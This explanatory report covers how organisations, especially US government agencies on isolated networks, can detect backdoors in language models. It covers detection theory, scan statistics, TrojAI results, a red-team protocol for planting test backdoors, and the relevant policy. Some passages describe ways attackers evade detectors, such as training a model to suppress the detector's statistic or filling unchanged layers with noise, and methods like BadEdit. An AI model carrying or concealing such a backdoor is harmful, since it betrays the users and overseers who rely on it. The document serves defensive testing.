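*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) works out when detection is possible in a simplified game. An attacker chooses an ordinary function *f* that answers yes or no. A random input is then selected as the trigger, and the attacker builds a backdoored function that disagrees with *f* on the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to tell which. This is more like monitoring live prompts than scanning a model before use.

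With unlimited computing, the best confidence the defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)).

The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". *VC* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the functions can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give either answer for a single number, but none gives yes for 3 and no for 5.

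The defender succeeds by using the function's outputs on other inputs to predict what a clean function would output on this one, which is easier when the function is less flexible. If the actual output differs from most of these predictions, the defender raises an alarm.

Suppose the hidden constant is 1. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that changes the answer on one input in a million, the defender's confidence is 1 − 0.001, or 99.9 per cent. With a VC dimension of 10 billion, the same backdoor reduces it to ½, the same as a coin toss. For 99 per cent confidence, the backdoor would have to affect no more than one input in a trillion. The VC dimension of neural networks grows with the number of parameters, so large models are harder to defend.

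Random tests are very unlikely to hit a rare trigger, but the rarity helps a defender who checks live inputs. That defender already has the suspicious input and only has to judge it. The rarer the trigger, the more of the model's other answers are evidence of how a clean model would behave. On an isolated network, this favours checking live inputs over random testing.

However, the formula assumes that the attacker cannot choose the trigger and that the defender has unlimited computing power. Real attackers do choose their triggers, and Christiano and colleagues show that defence can then fail completely. A defender with limited computing power can still efficiently defend any class of functions that is efficient to learn. If indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, though, the class of all programs of reasonable size cannot be defended efficiently. Decision trees of moderate size fall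 between these two cases. If their inputs are evenly distributed, a defender can check an input in the time it takes to run the tree once.

Khilar cites another formal result: a backdoor always reduces accuracy on clean data, and reduces it more if clean data often contains inputs like the trigger. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed therefore has a reason to avoid common words as triggers.

### Impossible, or only unsolved?

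Attackers have beaten many detectors without cryptography. Khilar, for example, trained models to keep the detector's own statistic low. Such failures are specific to one method, and somebody may fix them. The undetectability theorems rule out every efficient detector, including ones nobody has invented, but only for the models they cover. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection infeasible for large language models based on the results of a research programme, not a proof that no better method can exist.

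A real attacker may also have little need for a provably hidden backdoor, because one triggered by an ordinary phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" already passes most acceptance tests and takes much less skill to plant. The theorems matter most to a customer who wants a guarantee that a model from an untrusted developer has no backdoor, because they show that no general test of the finished model can provide one.

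Goldwasser and colleagues therefore looked for ways to disarm a backdoor without finding it. One is to run the model on several noisy copies of each input and average the answers, which cancels triggers smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger, and it is unclear how to add a small amount of noise to a sentence. Another is to train the model further, but they proved that an attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that ordinary training doesn't change it. A customer would probably notice that the model could no longer learn anything.

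Another suggested defense is to control the random numbers used in training. If the customer supplies them and the developer proves that it used them in an agreed training procedure, the developer can't insert the random-feature backdoor. Such proofs currently take far more computing than the training itself, and they don't help if the customer relies on the developer to design the procedure. An agency that trains a small model on its own machines can generate the random numbers itself and doesn't need a proof.

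## How much does a scan result tell you?

The probability that a model has a backdoor depends on both the scan result and how common backdoored models were before the scan. Microsoft's scanner looks for triggers in text the model has memorised. Its developers, Bullwinkel and colleagues, detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-reply backdoor, or 87.8 per cent.

Suppose 1 per cent of the models an organisation might receive have a backdoor like this, and the scanner wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. Both numbers are assumptions. Nobody has measured how common backdoors are in real models, and the scanner raised no false alarms in its published test.

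Among 10,000 such models, 100 have a backdoor and 9,900 don't. The scanner flags about 88 of the 100 and misses 12. It also flags 495 clean models, so only 88 of the 583 flagged models, or about 15 per cent, have a backdoor. Of the 9,417 models it clears, 12 have one, or about 0.13 per cent.

In symbols, if π is the share of models with a backdoor, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

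*P*(backdoor, if flagged) = *d*π / (*d*π + *f*(1 − π))

*P*(backdoor, if cleared) = (1 − *d*)π / ((1 − *d*)π + (1 − *f*)(1 − π)).

The detection rate is 87.8 per cent throughout the table, while the two assumptions vary. The last column uses a false positive rate of 5 per cent, but its values would hardly change with either of the other two rates.

| Assumed share with a backdoor | Flagged models with a backdoor, if *f* = 1% | If *f* = 5% | If *f* = 20% | Cleared models with a backdoor |
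|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.013% |
| 1% | 47% | 15% | 4% | 0.13% |
| 10% | 91% | 66% | 33% | 1.4% |

An agency with one model to examine has to choose a row by judgement. The starting figure should be higher for an anonymous upload to a public repository than for a signed file from a known developer, and higher for either if a hostile state is interested in the agency. Two sensible analysts could easily choose figures that differ by a factor of ten. They can still agree on how strong the evidence is, because a flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by *d*/*f*, or about 18, and a clear result divides them by about 8, whatever the odds were before.

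Some detectors report the probability that a model has a backdoor instead of a yes or no. That probability depends on how common backdoors were in the collection of models used to calibrate the detector. About half of the 19,264 models that TrojAI's testers made had one. If a detector calibrated on such a collection reports 90 per cent, that figure applies where half of all models have backdoors. Where only 1 per cent do, the same evidence gives a probability of about 8 per cent.

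### What zero false alarms allows

The scanner's published test had only 13 clean models, so the lack of false alarms doesn't establish a false positive rate of zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance that a scanner flags none of *n* unrelated clean models is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

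For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so *f* ≈ 3/*n*. With 13 models, this approximation gives 23 per cent, and the exact calculation gives 21 per cent. At that rate, if 1 per cent of models were backdoored, only about 4 per cent of flagged models would have a backdoor.

The 5 per cent false-alarm rate in the first example was therefore lower than the published sample can support. Supporting an upper limit of 5 per cent would require testing 59 clean models without a false alarm, and a limit of 1 per cent would require 299. The true rate may well be below 5 per cent, but the test was too small to establish that.

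The detection rate is uncertain too. If the 41 backdoored models were independent, the 95 per cent range would run from about 74 to 95 per cent. But 39 of them came from 13 combinations of base model and training method, each repeated with three random starting points. All 41 also had the same trigger and payload, so the results are much better evidence of how the scanner performs on different models than on different attacks.

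The same limit applies to misses. Khilar's 14 successes in 14 attempts are consistent with a miss rate of up to 19 per cent, or up to 39 per cent if the six trigger phrases are counted instead of the 14 models. The rescaled method produced no false positives on six clean models, which is also consistent with a false positive rate of up to 39 per cent.

### When the attacker does something else

The figures of 15 per cent and 0.13 per cent depend on the detection rate, which was measured on the backdoors in the test. A real attacker might use a different kind of backdoor, and the scanner might catch only 20 per cent of those. With the other assumptions unchanged, a flagged model would then have a backdoor about 4 per cent of the time and a cleared one 0.84 per cent of the time, which is barely below the starting probability of 1 per cent. If the scanner caught only 5 per cent of the backdoors,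 the same as its false alarm rate, neither result would change the probability.

Khilar measured how much this can matter by attacking one detector in several ways.

| What the attacker did | Triggers recovered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14 of 14 |
| Left the layers that the method reads unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Did the same, then retrained those layers on clean data as camouflage | 10 of 12 |
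| Left more layers unchanged than the method reads, then filled them with unrelated changes | 0 of 16 |
| Trained the model to keep the detector's statistic low | 0 of 8 |

In the fourth attack, Khilar filled the layers of eight models with random noise, and all eight backdoors still worked every time. The layers of the other eight were filled from a real clean fine-tune, which destroyed half of the backdoors, so some of those misses would not have harmed a defender. An average over the whole table would be meaningless, because a real attacker would choose which attack to use.

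A detector can also do worse than reported even when no attacker is trying to evade it. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft ran two rival detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on models they had backdoored themselves, and both had lower detection rates than their developers had claimed. The Microsoft team had an interest in that result and may not have tuned the rivals as well as their developers would have. But an agency that downloads a detector and runs it on unfamiliar models is in much the same position.

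An agency worried about triggers that are topics should not use the 87.8 per cent figure, because models with such triggers may reproduce too little of their poisoned data, as in the Harry Potter experiment by Haselhorst and colleagues. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

### How TrojAI kept its test models hidden

TrojAI has produced the largest public body of evidence on how detectors perform on models their developers haven't seen. For most rounds, the testers split the models into three sets. They published a labeled training set, kept a test set on NIST's machines to score submissions, and held back a holdout set to check whether teams had fitted their detectors to the test set.

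Teams never received the hidden models. Each team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a *container*, a single file that runs the same way on any suitable machine. NIST ran the container on the hidden models and returned the scores. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme wanted automatic tools, and people with access to the test models could have intervened by hand or worked out the answers themselves. The containers also had to be able to retrain the detector on a new collection of models, so that others could keep using it after its round ended.

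Teams could submit about every 12 hours, which created another risk. A team that keeps adjusting its detector until the test score rises may be fitting it to the peculiarities of the test set. This apparently didn't happen in the February 2021 image round, which had 1,007 public models and two hidden sets of 288 models each. The submissions that the testers examined did about equally well on both hidden sets.

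One team did overfit to the public models. Its second, third and fourth submissions to that round did very well on the public models but poorly on the hidden ones. Its fifth did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, and passed the round. An organisation that judged these detectors on the public models alone would have chosen an earlier version that did worse on the hidden models.

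The testers also ran detectors on models from other rounds. A detector from the team ARM-UCSD did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021, even though all three rounds involved image classification. Some teams' later detectors worked better across rounds, so this overfitting is not inevitable.

Later rounds had fewer public models, partly to encourage methods that could adapt to a new kind of model from very few examples. The first language-model round, in April 2024, had 12 public models and 12 hidden ones. If half of the hidden models were clean, a detector that classified all 12 correctly could still have a false positive rate of 39 per cent.

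### Training settings and trigger types

Reese and colleagues also looked for features of a model that made detectors more likely to misjudge it. They used only detectors that had performed fairly well, with an AUC of at least 0.85 in most rounds. Accuracy here means the share of verdicts that were correct.

| Round | Harder models | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition (finding names in text), May 2021 | Trigger type "word1" | 47% | 90% |
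| Language tasks, January 2022 | Trigger type "NERPhrase" | 32% | 86% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | Four or more passes through the training data | 75% | 94% |
| Image classification, September 2022 | Fewer than 15 classes | 76% | 87% |
| Question answering, August 2023 | TinyRoBERTa architecture | 74% | 88% |

The two trigger rows matter most. Every model with one of those triggers was poisoned, so accuracy in those rows is the detection rate. The detectors in the January 2022 row had an average AUC of 0.88 but caught only about a third of the models with one type of trigger. A detector can have a good overall score and still miss most attacks of one type.

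These comparisons don't prove that the listed feature caused the difference, because the groups of models also differed in other ways. For the February 2021 round, the team calculated that the settings they studied allowed about 900 million models, and they had analysed around 300.

The patterns also changed from round to round. Less accurate models were harder to judge in February 2021, but more accurate ones were harder in September 2022. Architecture made little difference in most rounds but a large one in August 2023. An agency therefore can't apply a correction from one of these rounds to its own model. It has to measure its detector's performance on models like its own.

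### Weak backdoors and natural trojans

Published tests include few backdoors that work only some of the time. In the scanner's test, 40 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors had an attack success rate of at least 96 per cent, and the other had a rate of 81 per cent. A test that compares answers in pairs could easily miss a backdoor with a weaker trigger. If the trigger changed only 12 of the scanner's 24 test answers to the fixed reply, only 66 of the 276 pairs of answers would match, or 24 per cent.

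TrojAI's evidence on whether weak backdoors are harder to detect is mixed. In the February 2021 image round, detectors were less reliable on models that responded less accurately to their triggers. The effect on detector accuracy averaged about 2 percentage points for one team and about 8 for another. The August 2022 object detection round showed the same pattern: detectors correctly classified 88 per cent of the models that scored above 0.40 on triggered images and 75 per cent of those that scored lower. But in February 2023 the detectors did worse on the higher-scoring models, correctly classifying 72 per cent of them and 91 per cent of the lower-scoring ones. Reese and colleagues suggest that the contradiction may come from measuring with a different set of images. An organisation should include weak backdoors in its own tests and not assume that they are either easier or harder to find.

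Reese and colleagues found that models often develop trojans by accident, and these natural trojans make the false positive rate ambiguous. An alarm about one is false if the scan is meant to detect tampering, but correct if it is meant to find anything an enemy could exploit. An organisation has to decide which of these it wants before it counts false alarms.

Whether natural trojans count as false alarms can greatly change the calculation. Suppose a tenth of clean models have a natural trojan that the scanner flags, and the scanner raises no other false alarms. If 1 per cent of models are backdoored, only 8 per cent of flagged models would have a planted backdoor. Most of the rest would still have a weakness worth fixing.

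TrojAI probably understates this problem, because its testers tried to make their models accurate and robust, which probably also removed some natural trojans. To estimate false alarms realistically, an organisation needs to test its scanner on clean models that have the same ordinary flaws as the models it uses.

### Combining detectors

Two detectors can be much better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose each catches 87.8 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models, and their errors are unrelated. If the organisation acts only when both flag a model, it catches 77 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 0.25 per cent of clean models. If 1 per cent of models have backdoors, about 76 per cent of the models flagged by both detectors would have one, compared with 15 per cent of those flagged by one detector. If the organisation acts when either detector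 flags a model, it catches 98.5 per cent of backdoors but wrongly flags nearly 10 per cent of clean models.

In practice, different detectors' errors are partly related. In the September 2022 image round, one team's detectors judged 95 per cent of the ResNet-50 models correctly but only 67 per cent of the MobileNet models. Another team's detectors scored 83 and 84 per cent, so they could have made up for the first team's weakness on MobileNet. The January 2022 trigger, which detectors caught only 32 per cent of the time, is less encouraging. That figure is an average over 25 detectors from four teams, and no team supplied more than 13. If the largest team's detectors had missed every model with this trigger and all the others had caught them, the average would have been about 48 per cent, so at least two teams' detectors must have missed some of these models.

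Detectors that rely on different evidence are the best candidates for combining. For example, an organisation could pair a weight comparison with Microsoft's scanner, since one uses what fine-tuning changed and the other uses what the model memorised. Reese and colleagues suggest using fast, less accurate defences alongside slow, more accurate ones, which would save computing time. But trying many combinations and keeping the best is another way to overfit, so the organisation should test its final choice on models it did not use to make that choice.

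### Testing a detector on your own models

An isolated organisation can run a small version of TrojAI on copies of the model it uses, if it can fine-tune that model. One team plants the backdoors and another runs the detector.

1. The planting team makes the test models. It puts backdoors in some copies and gives the others the same ordinary fine-tuning without a backdoor.
2. It checks each test model by measuring the attack success rate, how often the payload appears without the trigger, and the clean accuracy.
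3. It gives the detection team some labelled copies for setting the alarm threshold and keeps the rest hidden. At least one kind of trigger and one kind of payload should appear only in the hidden copies.
4. The detection team freezes its detector, including the settings and the threshold, as Khilar did before the main test.
5. Somebody outside the detection team runs the detector in a container on the hidden copies and returns only the totals.
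6. The planting team counts the misses for each kind of backdoor separately, and then the false alarms. A crash or an undecided result counts as an error.
7. Both teams repeat the test with new hidden copies after every change to the model, the detector or the software that runs them.

If the detector raises no false alarms on 60 clean hidden copies, the organisation could put an upper limit of about 5 per cent on the false-alarm rate for models like those copies. Twenty copies with one kind of backdoor give only a rough detection rate. If the detector catches 18 of them, the 95 per cent range for that rate is about 70 to 97 per cent. The organisation can then put the low end of its own detection range and its own upper limit for false alarms into the two formulas above.

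A useful set of planted backdoors would include different kinds of trigger, such as a rare phrase, an ordinary word, a topic and a date, with payloads that range from a fixed reply to a missing paragraph in a summary. Some should work only half the time. The planting team can also use more than one method. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which edits a model's weights directly and needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. It often achieved attack success rates near 100 per cent on models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters.

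Testers can easily plant a backdoor that is unrealistically simple to find. One of TrojAI's early language-model triggers was "mercury laboratory thermometer". The phrase was repeated so often during fine-tuning that the model completed it whenever the word "mercury" appeared, which gave the trigger away. The testers later used a subtler payload: the model answered the question correctly, then added an advertisement for a fictional product. This kind of payload is also fairly harmless if a test model leaks. Even so, the planting team should clearly mark every backdoored copy and keep it off servers used for real work.

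The labels can also be wrong. In TrojAI's March 2021 round, some models labelled clean turned out to be poisoned. The problem is worse for an organisation that makes its clean copies from a supplier's model, because if the original has a backdoor, every copy will inherit it. The detector could then flag all the copies, and the team might raise the threshold to remove what looked like false alarms. The team should include some clean models from another developer and investigate the supplier's model if the detector flags only its copies.

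Backdoors in fine-tuned copies are also easier to find than one the supplier planted during the original training, because the organisation can compare the copies with the model they came from. A good result on the copies is therefore evidence that the scan can detect tampering during later fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence that it can detect a backdoor from the original training.

A customer with only query access can't modify the weights, so it would need the host to make the copies. Without that help, it could put a secret instruction in the system prompt, such as an order to agree with the user whenever a certain phrase appears, and see whether its testers find the phrase. This tests how well people and query-based tools detect a hidden rule, but a backdoor in the weights may behave differently.

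Repeating the test matters even when the method hasn't changed. Reese and colleagues tried to run detectors from earlier rounds on the September 2022 models, but those detectors couldn't load the models because of upgrades to PyTorch, the software library used to build them.

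## What must an organisation have in place to do its own detection?

To scan its own models, an organisation needs skilled staff, spare computers, the right to read the weights, clean models for comparison, and a way to bring tools and warnings across the boundary. If one of these is missing, some of the methods described so far become impossible.

### People with both the clearance and the skills

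A systems administrator can check a hash, run a packaged scanner and read the result. It takes someone who has trained language models to do trigger inversion or activation matching, make test models, or decide whether an alarm comes from a backdoor or from an unusual learning rate.

On a classified network that person also needs a security clearance, and the US Department of Defense does not know how many such people it has. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Department fully define and identify its AI workforce. In August 2024 the Department planned to assign codes to AI jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in September 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 14 October 2026, reports workforce problems in the Department's work on responsible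 AI.

Cleared staff also need a secure room where they can examine a classified model. GAO found that losing secure workspace had made it harder for the Pentagon's operational test office, which tests weapon systems, to oversee classified work.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists. It also orders work on a reserve of outside experts and a training curriculum. Vincent's *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (2026) reports that in November the Pentagon was making AI a basic part of training for its cybersecurity staff. General training may help staff ask better questions about a model, but it is unlikely to teach them to build reference fine-tunes.

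### Weight access and reference models

An organisation that cannot access a model's weights is mostly limited to querying and monitoring the model. If it has the weights but not the base model, it cannot make most weight comparisons.

TrojAI's teams found a possible way to detect backdoors without a reference model. They trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then tested statistically how the students differed from it. The discrepancies were noticeable when the suspect model was poisoned. Reese and colleagues describe this as one of the most successful methods when little data is available. However, each student requires another training run, so an organisation without a reference model needs more computing power to use this method.

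### Software that someone has to inspect

Many detectors are research programs that depend on dozens of other software packages. Importing a detector carries the same risk as importing a model. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) mentions a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

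Staff can reduce the risk by running the detector on a separate machine with no network connection, where it can only read the model and write a short report. Simple methods are easier to import safely. A competent engineer could probably rewrite Lelle's weight statistic or Khilar's token score using mathematics libraries already approved for the network, while a large trigger inversion program might take months to review.

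The inspection should also cover whether the detector works. The Australian guidance warns that the effectiveness of AI security tools can be hard to verify and advises users to assess the tools themselves. For example, in TrojAI's language-model round, four teams had detectors with perfect scores on the official test models. On 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95 per cent of the time, the detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

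### Late warnings and secret findings

If a vendor discovers a trigger on Monday and the isolated network imports files every Friday, staff may use the affected model for four more days. An organisation can shorten this delay by naming someone to receive warnings and arranging an urgent route through the transfer point. Staff can then search their logs for the trigger and train a linear probe to recognise it.

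Reese and colleagues tested such probes on 40 language models with planted backdoors. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.998 when the payload immediately followed the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. These probes needed many triggered examples, which staff could generate from the reported trigger.

Reports from the organisation to the vendor are harder to arrange, because the trigger may be secret. The organisation should decide in advance who can approve sending a report and what a minimal one contains. A file hash, the model version and a general description of the payload would often be enough for the vendor to begin its own search.

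### What to do outside and what to do inside

Much of the work does not involve secrets, so an unclassified laboratory can do it. The laboratory can employ people without clearances, rent computers and discuss problems directly with the developer.

The laboratory should receive the same model file as the isolated network, check the developer's signature and run the full set of detectors. It can also make the reference fine-tunes and the test copies with planted backdoors. It then signs a report that includes the hash of the file it examined.

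Staff on the isolated network hash their own model file and compare the result with the hash in the report. This matters even when nobody has tampered with the file in transit, because a dishonest developer could send a clean model to the laboratory and a backdoored one to the agency. If the model runs in a classified cloud, the host may have to compute the hash, and the agency then has to trust the host.

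The Australian guidance recommends keeping a registry of versions that staff have verified, tested and approved, and testing every new version before use. The organisation can record the approved hashes in this registry and set up the isolated network to load only files that match them.

An organisation can examine models fine-tuned on classified data only on the isolated network. It also has to monitor live use there and test secret project names as possible triggers, since a list of those names must not go to the laboratory.

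The laboratory can send some reference data in a compact form. For Khilar's method, five complete fine-tunes of a 14-billion-parameter model would take 140 GB, but the method ultimately needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each token at each place it reads. For 50,000 tokens, that is 100,000 numbers, or about 400 kilobytes per place. A table of numbers is also much easier to inspect than a program. But staff who have only the table can't recalculate it for other layers, so they may still want the complete models.

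### When the deployed model differs from the scanned one

*Quantisation* stores a model's weights with fewer bits, often 4 or 8 instead of 16, to save memory. Suppose neighbouring values in the quantised file are 0.01 apart. A weight of 0.0149 becomes 0.01, while one of 0.0151 becomes 0.02, so a difference of 0.0002 in the scanned 16-bit file becomes 0.01 in the deployed one. An attacker who knows the rounding rule could in principle use this to make a backdoor that works only after quantisation, which a scan of the 16-bit file could miss.

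Scanning only the quantised file creates a different problem, because rounding can hide small changes to the weights. A 4-bit weight can take 16 values. If those values are evenly spaced from three standard deviations below zero to three above, they are 0.4 standard deviations apart, and the typical rounding error is 0.4/√12, or about 12 per cent of the typical size of a weight. Clean fine-tuning changed the weights in Khilar's models by about 0.1 per cent. If staff subtracted a 16-bit base model from the quantised suspect, the rounding error would be more than 100 times larger than the change they were looking for.

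Staff should compare weights in the 16-bit file and run behavioural tests on the quantised one. They should also quantise the approved file themselves. If they use simple rounding, a colleague can repeat the step and get the same hash, but methods that adjust the rounding to sample text may not produce identical files.

If staff fine-tune the model after delivery, the laboratory's result still applies to the starting model but not to whatever the later training added.

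Serving code can affect detection even when the weights are identical. The code may add a system prompt, supply today's date or format the conversation in a way the laboratory never tested. Some fast serving programs also don't expose the attention values that Microsoft's scanner needs, so testers have to load the model in slower software, and their result doesn't cover the code that users rely on.

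The organisation can give both installations the same 1,000 prompts and compare the token probabilities. Different kinds of hardware normally produce small differences, but large ones suggest a different model or configuration. This check won't find a hidden branch that acts only on a trigger.

### A rough budget for two models

The estimates below are illustrative arithmetic for models with 14 and 70 billion parameters, because there appear to be no published figures for the computing resources a complete examination needs at these sizes. They assume graphics processors (GPUs) that each have 80 GB of memory and perform 200 trillion useful calculations per second.

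Reading or writing a token takes about two calculations per parameter, and training a LoRA adapter takes about four. To try every token in a 128,000-token vocabulary on 150 prompts, staff would run the model 19.2 million times. At 100 tokens each time, the 14-billion-parameter model would need

2 × (14 × 10⁹) × (1.92 × 10⁹) / (2 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 269,000 seconds,

or about 75 GPU-hours.

The budget also includes five reference adapters and 100 test copies, 60 clean and 40 with planted backdoors. Each adapter trains on 20 million tokens. The time for one run of the detectors is a guess based on activation matching. Published experiments with that method took tens of processor-hours in total, on models about half the size of the smaller one here.

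| Item | 14 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the weights at 16 bits | 28 GB | 140 GB |
| Suspect, base model and five references stored in full | 196 GB | 980 GB |
| Training the five reference adapters | 8 GPU-hours | 39 GPU-hours |
| Running the detectors once on the suspect | 10 GPU-hours | 50 GPU-hours |
| Trying every single token as a trigger | 75 GPU-hours | 373 GPU-hours |
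| Training 100 test copies | 156 GPU-hours | 778 GPU-hours |
| Running the detectors on the test copies | 1,000 GPU-hours | 5,000 GPU-hours |
| **Total for one version** | **About 1,250 GPU-hours** | **About 6,240 GPU-hours** |
| **Four versions a year** | **About 5,000 GPU-hours** | **About 25,000 GPU-hours** |

A machine with eight GPUs could do a year's work on the smaller model in about 26 days and on the larger model in about 130 days. More than 90 per cent of that time goes to measuring how well the detectors work. An organisation that skipped this measurement would avoid most of the computing but wouldn't know how much to trust a clean result.

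Each model fine-tuned inside the network adds at least one more detector run. Weekly fine-tunes would add about 520 GPU-hours a year for the smaller model and 2,600 for the larger.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time. Full fine-tuning commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state, or 224 GB for the smaller model and 1,120 GB for the larger. The larger model therefore won't fit on one eight-GPU machine with 640 GB. If the suspect model was fully fine-tuned, LoRA references may be a poor comparison, and the organisation would need a second machine to fully fine-tune references for the larger model.

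TrojAI's testers ran into similar limits. They trained 209 language models for one round but studied linear probes on only 40, citing limited time and resources. The programme also lists models with more than 7 billion parameters as a gap, so both budgets are for tests at sizes it did not cover.

Staff time could easily cost more than the computers. Two engineers spending six weeks on each of four versions a year would use 48 person-weeks, or roughly one full-time job. Monitoring takes far more staff time, since reading every alert on a busy network could occupy more than ten people.

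### Binding rules in the United States

NSPM-11 applies to US defence and intelligence agencies, and to other agencies that use national security systems. It requires them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

A backdoor would give an attacker this ability to degrade a system. Read literally, the memorandum therefore calls for a guarantee that no scan can provide. An agency that tried to comply through a contract clause would bind the supplier but still not know whether the weights contain a backdoor.

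The memorandum also calls for rigorous testing without naming a method. It gave officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard test methods and baseline AI security practices for review. An annex to the memorandum is classified, and some of the test methods may be too, so an agency should ask the NSA what now applies to its network. *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, predicts that the memorandum's principles will become contract requirements.

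Section 1512 of the annual defence policy law enacted in December 2025 gives the Secretary of Defense 180 days to put in place a security policy for AI (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The policy must cover model tampering, supply chain attacks, testing, auditing and monitoring.

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework that covers data poisoning, insider threats and continuous monitoring. The Department of Defense must then use its purchasing regulations or similar action to impose the framework's practices on contractors that develop, store or host its AI systems. Contractors have no duty under this section until it does so.

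*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (AGORA, 2025) requires a central team to finish a common assessment framework by June 2027, and the Department to use it to assess all major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if, among other conditions, at least 500 people in the Department use it each year. A specialised model with 40 users on a classified network would therefore be exempt, however sensitive its work. An analysis in Lawfare warns that the framework may focus less on safety than the law's wording suggests.

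A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 covers AI services that Pentagon components use to develop proprietary software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, these services must meet the Department's AI cybersecurity requirements and let officials audit and monitor their use. Software teams must also record which models and versions they used.

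Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes a clause for certain language-model purchases by the General Services Administration, the federal government's central buying agency. The clause took effect on 19 October, and its requirements include notice of model changes and security incidents. It doesn't automatically apply to defence or intelligence contracts, but defence and intelligence agencies could copy its terms.

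Congress is considering further measures. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a proposal to make large AI suppliers report acute national security risks to the Pentagon within 72 hours. Another bill, S. 4656 (text on GovInfo), includes poisoning and supply chain compromise in its list of incidents. A draft defence policy bill from the House Armed Services Committee would create a programme in the Department for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

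### Official advice

The Australian guidance is the most specific allied advice on models from outside suppliers. The NSA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea co-signed it. It describes backdoor poisoning, links it to NIST's classification of attacks, and warns that a hash of a dataset won't reveal changes made before publication. It recommends testing throughout a model's life, monitoring inputs and outputs, and considering model scanners, but requires none of these.

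A May 2025 information sheet by the NSA's AI Security Center, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others focuses on data. Its recommendations include digital signatures, secure storage and tracking where data came from. NIST's security publications are generally voluntary for private companies, but a law or contract can make them binding. For example, Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to use NIST's main cybersecurity series as far as feasible.

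Reese and colleagues go further than these documents on testing. They recommend a dedicated AI "red team", which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, or a certification body that rigorously tests models before critical use. They also recommend standard test methods, stronger protection against insiders and more investment in research.

None of the public rules and guidance described here requires a test specifically for backdoors. An agency could therefore meet the general testing requirements with ordinary accuracy and security tests, which a backdoored model with a rare trigger would probably pass.

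### Terms to put in the contract

An organisation has the most influence over a vendor before it signs. It should try to obtain:

- **Weight access.** Named staff may read the weights and activations inside the network, or an agreed laboratory may do so.
- **A reference.** The vendor supplies the base model. If it refuses, it runs agreed comparisons in front of the customer's experts.
- **Permission to test.** The customer may make fine-tuned copies, plant harmless backdoors in them and run its own detectors.
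- **Signed versions.** Every delivery comes with a signed hash, and the customer may keep old versions for comparison.
- **Prompt warnings.** The vendor reports model changes and suspected tampering within a fixed time, including problems at its subcontractors.
- **Local records.** The host provides complete logs and token probabilities, and lets the customer audit its staff's access.
- **Permission to share.** The customer may give its results to other government users of the model.

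Vendors will probably resist handing over a base model or letting outsiders read the weights. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that Pentagon officials may request details of a model's training, evaluations and safeguards to judge its political neutrality. A buyer could ask for the same information for a security review, though it is no substitute for the weights.

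### Shared government testing or separate testing?

Shared testing would avoid much duplicated work. If ten agencies used the same 70-billion-parameter model and each followed the budget above, their testing would take about 250,000 GPU-hours a year, compared with 25,000 if one central laboratory did it for all of them. The laboratory could also bring scarce experts together, build a larger collection of test models and demand better access from vendors.

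The US government already has some of what an organisation needs to do its own detection. Section 1533 requires procedures for the Pentagon to reuse other agencies' assessments. The same law also directs the intelligence agencies to evaluate commercial AI tools in classified settings, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). NSPM-11 calls for a test range for national security AI and for exchanges of data and models accessible from several secure networks. The White House's 2025 AI plan promotes sharing information about AI threats between agencies, according to ExecutiveGov. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a framework for assessing frontier models, according to DeCesare's *What Trump’s Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean for GovCons* (2026).

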